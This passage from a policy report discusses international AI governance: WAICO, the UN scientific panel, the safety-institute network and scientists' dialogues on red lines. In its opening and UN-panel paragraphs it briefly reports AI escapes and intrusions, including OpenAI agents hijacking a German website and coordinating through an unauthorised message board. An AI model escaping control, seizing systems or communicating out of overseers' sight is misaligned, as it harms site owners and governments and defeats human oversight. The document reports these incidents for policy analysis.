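Even the first measure should soon include other countries. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists several escapes and intrusions from the summer, including one by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and another in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion into his government's health statistics. A warning sent through a channel between Washington and Beijing would reach Germany or Australia only if the US or China passed it on.

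Open-weight models already in circulation would remain a problem however many countries joined. Governments can stop new releases and limit the large groups of chips used to improve old models. But the treaty would let someone with 16 unmonitored H100s spend up to 18 days retraining a model they had already downloaded, and inspectors might not notice if the work ran longer. Countries would have to rely on other defences, such as screening DNA orders, against a model that can already help make a pathogen.

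Many countries would also object to rules written by two powers. At the Security Council, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join their treaty for the security and access to AI it would offer, and they would sanction some of those that refused. But the treaty would also deny AI chips to countries outside it, which is the kind of denial Pakistan warned against.

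The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that an unequal agreement can still become almost universal. It allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons, yet it has 191 members. India, which called the treaty discriminatory, never joined, and neither did Pakistan or Israel. North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think one superintelligence built outside the agreement could be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so for them even one failure of this kind would be too many.

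### Three bodies with different members

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is China's offer to countries that feel left out of AI governance. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Eight more countries soon joined, but no major Western democracy has.

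WAICO is more about access to AI than catastrophic risk. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists WAICO's three priorities as helping members build their AI skills, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN. The founding agreement mentions reducing risks, but testing or limiting models is not among the priorities. SESEC also asks whether members with little AI expertise will simply adopt Chinese standards.

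WAICO is still being set up. On 6 November China became the first of its founding members, by then numbering 38, to approve the agreement (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)). Its decision-making Council will be able to admit non-members as observers, so the United States could attend without joining. WAICO could help spread a measure that Washington and Beijing had already agreed on, such as a common format for incident warnings, to countries that would not accept it from Washington alone.

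The United States belongs to a different group, which it formed in November 2024 by bringing together the AI safety institutes of nine countries and the European Union, without China. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and now concentrates on how to measure and evaluate advanced AI. In an early exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. American and Chinese testers would face the same difficulty, so the network's methods would be a practical starting point for the AI dialogue. Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO, and could host a joint exercise so that neither superpower would have to organise it.

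Both Americans and Chinese sit on the UN's scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises evidence and does not prescribe policy. In September it published an account of the July escape, which describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). Such accounts are valuable because officials in both countries can use them without relying on a rival government or on the company responsible.

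Guterres wants independent oversight and a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Britain will try to work through the G20 when it takes over the group's presidency in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wants members to agree on a single set of global safety standards. The G20 includes the United States, China, France and India, so it covers most of the important AI developers without requiring every country's consent.

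### Have the scientists' meetings influenced governments?

Scientists have already agreed on much of what governments have not. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers since 2023, and their statements have become more specific:

| Meeting | Main recommendation |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Governments should coordinate on AI safety and require developers to register the most capable models. |
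| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its developers or regulators. |
| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare together for AI emergencies, and fund independent research on safety and verification. |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should show that a system is safe before deploying it, and governments should set red lines that others can verify. |

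It is hard to show that these statements changed policy. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. Some of the Chinese participants advise their government, so they may have had some influence, but officials had been working on AI rules for years. The incident channel resembles the emergency preparation that the Venice meeting recommended, but it came two years later, after a summer of incidents that probably did more to bring it about.

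The link is clearer at the UN. Bengio, who helped start the dialogues and now co-chairs the scientific panel, asked the Security Council to support AI that is safe by design, which the Shanghai statement had also recommended. The scientists' recommendation therefore reached the Council, but the Council did not act on it.

Other Track 2 meetings may have helped with the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had been discussing military AI since 2019, which gave both governments tested ideas to draw on.

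The Cold War offers better evidence that such meetings can work. At the Pugwash conferences and similar meetings in the 1960s, American scientists argued to their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The Soviet leadership first rejected the idea, then accepted it in the ABM Treaty of 1972. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives and interviews to trace how the scientists had helped persuade Soviet leaders. Comparable records of Chinese decisions on AI may stay closed for decades.

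In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including scientists such as Bengio, called on governments to agree on enforceable red lines for AI by the end of 2026. By early December 2026, governments had announced no such agreement.
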